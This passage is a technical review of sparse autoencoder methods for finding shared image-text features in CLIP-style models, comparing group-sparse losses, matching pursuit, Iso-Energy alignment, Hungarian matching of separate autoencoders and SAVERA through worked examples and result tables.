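The method also helped on other encoders, although less evenly. With AIMv2, ImageNet accuracy rose from 44.3% to 52.2%. With SigLIP2, it rose only from 45.1% to 48.1%, even though the number of features active for at least one image and one caption more than doubled, from 3,206 to 6,972. The accuracy gain was probably small relative to that increase because a single image and a single caption are enough for a feature to count.

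The group-sparse SAE also gave better names to the features behind the blonde-hair classifier. The leading names included "cactus" and "heron" with the standard SAE, but "blond girl", "blonde woman" and "young blonde" with the loss and mask. Kaushik and colleagues point out that "girl" and "woman" suggest the classifier relies partly on gender, which the standard SAE's names did not indicate. This reliance is a known problem with this set of celebrity photographs.

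This is useful evidence that the new feature directions lie closer to text vectors, because each name comes from the text vector most similar to the direction. It doesn't show whether captions about blonde hair activate the features. The evidence also comes from only one classifier, and the researchers ranked the features by how well their directions match that classifier, regardless of how often the features activate.

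### Choosing features one at a time

Matching pursuit changes how the SAE selects features and has no term that rewards agreement between images and text. *From Flat to Hierarchical* builds an SAE around this older algorithm, which works as follows:

1. Start with the whole input as the remainder.
2. Find the feature whose direction has the largest dot product with the remainder.
3. Use that dot product as the feature's activation, and subtract the feature's contribution from the remainder.
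4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

A TopK SAE scores all features once, so several of its active features can represent the same part of the input. Suppose a caption about a giraffe has the vector (2, 1), where the first coordinate marks it as text and the second represents giraffes. The dictionary contains three features.

| Feature | Direction | First score | Score after subtracting "text" |
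|---|---|---|---|
| text | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| long sentence | (0.96, −0.28) | 1.64 | −0.28 |
| giraffe | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

If two features can be active, choosing those with the highest initial scores selects "text" and "long sentence" and omits "giraffe". Matching pursuit selects "text", subtracts its contribution from the vector, and then selects "giraffe". For a photograph with the vector (−2, 1), it could select an image marker and then the same giraffe feature. A TopK SAE can also learn encoder weights that avoid the omission, so the example shows only how matching pursuit could help.

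The method is designed for hierarchies of concepts, in which the direction for a general concept such as "animal" is perpendicular to the directions for more specific ones. After each step, the remainder is perpendicular to the feature just chosen, so the next choice adds something new. The error can't increase from one step to the next, which means a user can add steps after training.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* found more evenly spread modality scores with this SAE than with standard ones. However, Dhimoïla and colleagues found that this SAE linked images and captions mostly through one-modality features in the small CLIP model and SigLIP2. Shared features contributed more than half of the link in their other four models, and in the small CLIP model when the dictionary was larger. The modality score describes each feature separately, so many features can have balanced scores while a few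 one-modality features contribute most of the similarity between images and captions. The two studies also used different image-caption data.

### A reward for similar codes

Dhimoïla and colleagues start from what they call the Iso-Energy Assumption, that a truly shared concept has the same average squared activation in images and text. They add a term to the loss of a matching-pursuit SAE:

−β × average cosine similarity between the codes of an image and its caption

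If the two codes are identical, every feature has equal energy in both modalities, but features can have equal energy without the codes matching. For example, a feature that fires for pugs in photographs and umpires in captions can satisfy the assumption if both are equally common and activate it equally strongly. The loss would not reward this feature unless captions of pug photographs mentioned umpires. The loss is therefore stricter than the assumption behind it and, unlike the assumption, requires matching image-caption pairs.

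The SAE can also lower this loss with a feature that is active on every input. For example, if an image activates that feature at strength 3 and a dog feature at strength 1, and its caption activates the same constant feature at 3 and an unrelated feature at 1, the two codes have a cosine similarity of 0.9 although they share no content. This loss does not penalize similarity between mismatched pairs, as contrastive training would.

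In a test on CLIP, the term had almost no effect when β was below 0.0001, and constant features appeared in every case when β was above 0.001. Dhimoïla and colleagues used a value near 0.0001 for their main results and report no constant features in them. They acknowledge that choosing β remains a weakness of the method.

The gain from alignment looks less impressive in the comparison of SAE types than it does next to plain matching pursuit. For each SAE on CLIP, the table gives the share of the bridge score that involves at least one shared feature, and the drop in retrieval after removing all one-modality features.

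| SAE | Bridge share, 4,096 features | Drop in retrieval | Bridge share, 32,768 features | Drop in retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 32% | 0.134 | 63% | −0.024 |
| JumpReLU | 49% | 0.06 | 59% | 0.028 |
| TopK | 66% | 0.05 | 64% | 0.024 |
| BatchTopK | 49% | 0.05 | 73% | 0.089 |
| Matching pursuit | 25% | 0.22 | 53% | 0.13 |
| Matching pursuit with alignment | 81% | 0.12 | 73% | 0.052 |

The smaller dictionaries use about 20 active features per input, and the larger ones about 50. Alignment clearly improves matching pursuit at both sizes. But in the smaller dictionary, an ordinary TopK SAE already has a share of 66%, and removing its one-modality features does less damage. In the larger dictionary, BatchTopK without alignment matches the aligned SAE's share.

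Matching pursuit reconstructs more accurately than TopK in the smaller dictionary, with an error of 0.14 against 0.22. The aligned version has a slightly higher error than plain matching pursuit, at 0.16. It suits users who want both accurate reconstruction and shared features, but the increase from 25% to 81% is large partly because plain matching pursuit has an unusually low share in this dictionary.

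### The cost of merging two directions

*Same Concept, Different Directions* argues that rewarding shared features during training makes reconstruction worse if a concept has different directions in images and text. Its Proposition 1 derives this for the group-sparse loss in the simplest case, with one concept, one active feature per input, and an SAE that uses the same directions for encoding and decoding.

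Suppose the image and text directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees, and the concept always has strength 1. The SAE then has three options:

- **Two features.** Each direction gets its own feature. The reconstruction is perfect, and the total loss is 2λ.
- **One shared feature.** Its direction lies halfway between the two. Each input activates it at 0.87, which leaves a squared error of 0.25 per modality. The total loss is 0.5 + 1.22λ.
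- **No active feature.** The SAE reconstructs nothing, and the total loss is 2.

The table shows the loss for each option at different values of λ.

| λ | Two features | One shared feature | No active feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 2 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 1.72 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 3.00 | 2.34 | 2 |

Two features are best up to a λ of about 0.65. Between 0.65 and 1.22, the SAE merges the directions and accepts the reconstruction error. Above 1.22, it switches the concept off. For a general cosine similarity ρ and strength z, it merges the directions when λ exceeds

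(1 − ρ)E[z²] / ((2 − √(1 + ρ))E[z])

where E is an average over inputs. Closer directions merge at a lower λ.

The weight needed to merge two features is lower when their activations are weaker, so even Kaushik and colleagues' weight of 0.05 could merge some features. If a vector of length 1 consists of 32 equally strong, perpendicular features, each has an activation of about 0.18. The weight needed to merge directions 60 degrees apart then falls from 0.65 to 0.11. At a weight of 0.05, the SAE would merge only directions with a similarity above about 0.8. This rough estimate suggests that the loss mainly joins features that already have similar directions.

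The exact thresholds also depend on the SAE using the same directions to encode and decode. If the SAE can choose activation values freely, it can lower the penalty by shrinking them as well as by merging features. The thresholds in the example then rise from 0.65 and 1.22 to about 0.91 and 2.45.

A more important limit is that the proposition allows only one active feature per input. With a second active feature, an image and its caption can share a feature without any reconstruction error, as in the giraffe example. Here, the caption would use the image feature at 0.5 and a perpendicular feature at 0.87. The group-sparse penalty would be √(1² + 0.5²) + 0.87, or about 1.98, slightly less than the penalty of 2 for separate features. The proposition therefore shows a trade-off for very sparse codes, but not for every shared dictionary.

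Proposition 2 applies the same example to the Iso-Energy loss. Two separate features have a total loss of 0, and a shared one has a loss of 0.5 − 0.75λ. When λ is above 0.67, the SAE merges the two directions, again with an error of 0.25 per modality. Switching the concept off never lowers the loss. The proposition uses the plain dot product of the two codes as the reward, but Dhimoïla and colleagues scale the codes to length 1 first. With their version, the reward for the shared feature would be λ instead of 0.75λ, so the threshold would be 0.5.

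### Separate autoencoders with matched features

To avoid this trade-off, *Same Concept, Different Directions* trains separate SAEs on images and text and computes the correlations between their features, as it did to measure directions. It then matches the features in two steps:

1. Use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation.
2. Renumber the text features so that each one has the same number as its image counterpart.

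Renumbering the features doesn't change their directions, so reconstruction is exactly as good as before. Each shared feature now has one number but two directions, one for images and one for text. Anyone who uses the codes has to know whether an input is an image or text to choose the right SAE.

The best total matching isn't always the best match for each feature, as these invented correlations show.

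| | Text feature "dog" | Text feature "walk" |
|---|---|---|
| Image feature "dog" | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Image feature "leash" | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Matching the image feature for dogs with the text feature for dogs leaves the image feature for leashes with the text feature for walks, for a total of 0.8. Pairing the dog image feature with the walk text feature, and the leash image feature with the dog text feature, gives a total of 0.9, so the algorithm chooses those pairs. It can therefore miss a strong correct match when two moderate matches have a higher total.

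One-to-one matching also doesn't suit concepts that split differently in the two modalities, such as bananas in CLIP, where one text feature is linked to several image features. The algorithm can match only one of these image features to the text feature and has to assign the others elsewhere. It excludes dead features but sets no minimum correlation, so it could match the feature for photographs with rounded edges to a text feature even if no text feature fits.

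The paper first tested the method on synthetic data in which each shared concept's image and text directions were 0.5 apart in cosine distance. Matching recovered the correct directions better than either added loss and gave paired inputs more similar codes. A stronger Iso-Energy term improved alignment but made the recovered directions less accurate, as the theory predicts. A strong enough group-sparse loss worsened both alignment and accuracy.

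The synthetic data suit the matching method well. Every shared concept has exactly one direction per modality, and an image and its caption contain it at the same strength. Each concept appears in about 500 of the 50,000 training pairs, which is enough to estimate correlations reliably. In real data, captions leave things out and many concepts are much rarer.

### Results on retrieval and classification

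For real data, *Same Concept, Different Directions* trained all the SAEs on about 2.8 million captioned web images. Each separate SAE had half as many features as the shared one, so the total size was the same. The researchers then ranked captions for each COCO image by how similar their codes were to the image's code. Recall@1 is the percentage of images for which a correct caption ranked first. Each table cell gives Recall@1 followed by zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, both in percent and averaged over three runs.

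| Model and active features | Shared SAE | With Iso-Energy loss | With group-sparse loss | Separate SAEs, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small, 16 | 3.0 / 12.6 | 4.2 / 15.3 | 5.1 / 20.3 | 13.3 / 22.9 |
| CLIP, small, 32 | 6.1 / 15.7 | 4.7 / 13.0 | 7.1 / 26.6 | 16.0 / 25.1 |
| CLIP, small, 64 | 9.8 / 15.0 | 9.0 / 16.3 | 11.8 / 33.0 | 11.2 / 19.3 |
| CLIP, large, 32 | 18.2 / 38.9 | 16.8 / 39.4 | 14.2 / 45.0 | 22.6 / 35.9 |
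| OpenCLIP, small, 32 | 8.9 / 18.7 | 9.2 / 18.9 | 10.1 / 34.3 | 21.0 / 29.2 |
| OpenCLIP, large, 32 | 26.5 / 50.9 | 27.1 / 50.3 | 23.7 / 53.9 | 27.4 / 42.4 |

The main experiment used the small CLIP model with 32 active features. Matching achieved more than twice the Recall@1 of any other method. It also led when captions were used to find images, scoring 11.4% compared with 4.3% for the group-sparse loss. Before matching, the separate SAEs scored 0.0% because features with the same number were unrelated. The correlations therefore identify many useful links between image and text features.

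In this experiment, SAEs trained with the group-sparse loss classified ImageNet images slightly more accurately than the separate SAEs, at 26.6% against 25.1%. Their reconstruction error on COCO was higher, at 0.105 against 0.089, as the theory would suggest. Both accuracies are far below the 60% that the original vectors reached with the same CLIP model in Dhimoïla and colleagues' test.

In other settings, the advantage of matching was smaller or disappeared. With 64 active features, the group-sparse loss had a slightly higher Recall@1 than matching and scored almost 14 points higher on ImageNet. With the large OpenCLIP model, matching beat the Iso-Energy loss by 0.3 points in Recall@1, but the standard deviation of matching's results across runs was 2.2 points. On ImageNet, the matched SAEs did worse than the ordinary shared SAE for both large models.

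ImageNet may be harder for the matching method because the method estimates links from captions, which rarely name the specific breeds or objects that make up many ImageNet classes. A shared SAE can still use one direction for a rarely named class in both modalities if the model has such a direction. Comparing accuracy between classes that captions mention often and classes they mention rarely would test this explanation.

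### How the rivals' own results compare

The group-sparse loss improved accuracy more in this comparison than in the original study by Kaushik and colleagues. With the small CLIP model, it raised ImageNet accuracy by 10.9 points, from 15.7% to 26.6%. All the accuracies were higher in the original study, where the loss alone added 5.1 points, from 30.3% with the standard SAE to 35.4%.

The studies used the same collection of captioned images, the same total number of features and 32 active features per input. But Kaushik and colleagues used a CLIP model with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, while the small model in *Same Concept, Different Directions* uses patches of 32 by 32. One study trained with batches of 128 pairs and the other with batches of 1,024. The later paper describes the rival method only as an added loss and doesn't mention the random mask, which had brought the original result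 to 37.3%. Its comparison may therefore understate the complete method's performance.

The comparison is less informative about the Iso-Energy loss. Recall@1 fell from 6.1% to 4.7% when the loss was added in the main experiment, but results with the loss had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so the decrease could be noise. More importantly, the experiment added the loss to a TopK SAE, whereas Dhimoïla and colleagues designed and tuned it for matching pursuit. Reconstruction error barely changed, from 0.090 to 0.091, which suggests that the loss may have been too weak to have much effect. A fair test would retune β for the TopK SAE or use the original matching-pursuit SAE.

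The two papers also use "retrieval" for different tests. Dhimoïla and colleagues compare the SAE's reconstructed vectors in batches of 256 pairs, while *Same Concept, Different Directions* compares the codes. Reconstructed vectors can match even when the codes have little in common, so the low Recall@1 does not contradict the earlier retrieval results.

### Steering images with features chosen from text

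Steering gives a more direct test of whether a matched pair represents the same concept. *Same Concept, Different Directions* carried it out for all 80 object classes in COCO:

1. For a class such as "dog", find the text feature whose average activation differs most between captions that mention the class and random captions that don't.
2. Take the direction of the matched image feature.
3. Add this direction to the vectors of 100 images that contain no object of the class.
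4. Search for the test images closest to each changed vector, and check whether they contain the object.

The matching method scored highest on both measures of how early images with the target object appeared in the search results. The researchers chose the feature from captions alone and measured its effect on image search, so a wrong match should usually fail. The test also used 8,000 edited images, which makes it much broader than a few selected examples.

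Some of the matching method's advantage may come from always using a direction learned only from images. A shared SAE has one direction per feature. If the feature with the largest difference in captions fires only for text, adding its direction to an image vector may move the vector towards text in general. Choosing an image feature directly from labelled photographs would give an upper limit, and the matching method's distance from that limit would measure the loss from matching.

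The paper also reports higher monosemanticity scores for the separate SAEs in both modalities. This suggests that separate training gives more coherent features, but the scores don't measure whether the matches are correct.

### One code with separate decoders

A method can also give images and text the same feature numbers from the start while keeping separate directions for reconstruction. VL-SAE, which *SAVERA* cites as a study of concepts in a shared sparse space, does this with one encoder and two decoders. The encoder calculates each feature's activation from the distance between the input and that feature's vector. If an image vector and a caption vector are 0.1 apart, their distances to any feature's vector can differ by at most 0.1, so their activations will be similar.

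This guarantee is useful only if matching inputs are already close. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.3, which is typical of CLIP pairs, are 1.18 apart. Their distances to a feature could differ by up to 1.18, so the guarantee means almost nothing for them. The method therefore depends on closely aligning the vectors before they reach the encoder. Its two decoders then allow the "dog" feature to have the same activation value for photographs and text but a different direction for each.

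SPARC is stricter and selects one set of active features for inputs that describe the same thing. An image and its caption therefore have the same active features, but the selection rule forces this agreement, so it isn't evidence of shared meaning. If the caption of a crowded street photo mentions only a dog, the common set either includes features for things the caption doesn't mention or leaves out parts of the street.

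*SAVERA* (which is also the name of its method) connects two models that nobody trained together, the image model DINOv2 and the language model Vicuna. Both stay frozen. A shared sparse encoder processes the original image features, a version of them adapted to language, and the text. Each of the three has its own decoder. The training aligns the adapted image features with text in two ways:

- **By example.** It makes the combined code of an image similar to that of its caption and different from those of other captions.
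- **By feature.** It records how strongly a feature responds to each image and each caption, and raises the correlation between these two lists. It also lowers the correlations between different features.

The matching method in *Same Concept, Different Directions* uses the same kind of correlation table, but it only renumbers features that training has already fixed. *SAVERA* changes the features themselves until the table has high values on the diagonal and low values elsewhere. This may make features less accurate for concepts that often occur together. Photographs of leashes usually show dogs, so accurate "dog" and "leash" features should be correlated across modalities, but the loss penalizes that correlation.

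On COCO captions, the complete system scored 0.56 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, while the best of seven other ways to connect the two models scored 0.51. It correctly answered about 83% of questions about whether an object was present, compared with 74% for the next best method. The system also includes attention layers that combine image features with the user's prompt, so these scores don't show how much the sparse features contributed or whether each stands for one concept.

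### Using the methods on image patches

The table lists what the methods need and whether their image-text tests used patches.

| Method | Use of matching image-text pairs | Direction of a shared feature | Tested on patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-sparse loss and mask | During training | Same in both | No |
| Iso-Energy loss | During training | Same in both | No |
| Matching pursuit alone | None | Same in both | No |
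| Separate SAEs, matched | After training | One per modality | No |
| *SAVERA* | During training | One per modality | Yes |

The training data may not all need to be paired. Kaushik and colleagues suggest applying their loss only to paired data and training on reconstruction alone for the rest. They expect even a small number of pairs to help, but leave this for future work.

*SAVERA* encodes each of an image's 576 patches separately, but it combines the codes across patches and across words before aligning the two. Combining codes this way would also let the other methods work on a generative model such as Qwen2.5-VL, where no rule pairs patches with words. One could take each feature's highest activation across patches and its highest across words, then either apply the group-sparse loss to the two resulting lists or use them to compute correlations for matching features.

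Whether a feature satisfies the Iso-Energy Assumption can depend on how its activations are combined across patches or words. Suppose a dog covers 10 of an image's 256 patches, the caption has eight words including "dog", and a dog feature activates at strength 1 on exactly those 10 patches and that word. Its average squared activation is about 0.04 over the patches and 0.125 over the words, so the assumption would fail even though the feature is perfect. Its maximum activation is 1 in both the image and the caption.

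Dictionary size is another obstacle for the Hungarian algorithm. The Qwen2.5-VL dictionaries of Liao and colleagues have 114,688 features, 28 times as many as each of the separate CLIP dictionaries. The number of steps can grow with the cube of the number of features, so matching image and text dictionaries of that size could take about 22,000 times as much computation as matching the CLIP dictionaries. Researchers could reduce the computation by considering only the strongest few correlations for each feature.

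Combining patches also hides fragmentation. A dog feature that fires on one patch of the dog has the same highest activation as one that covers the whole animal, so both could match the text feature for "dog" equally well. To fix both failures, a method would also need to act on the mask itself, for example with Spatial-SAE's penalty on differences between neighbouring patches.
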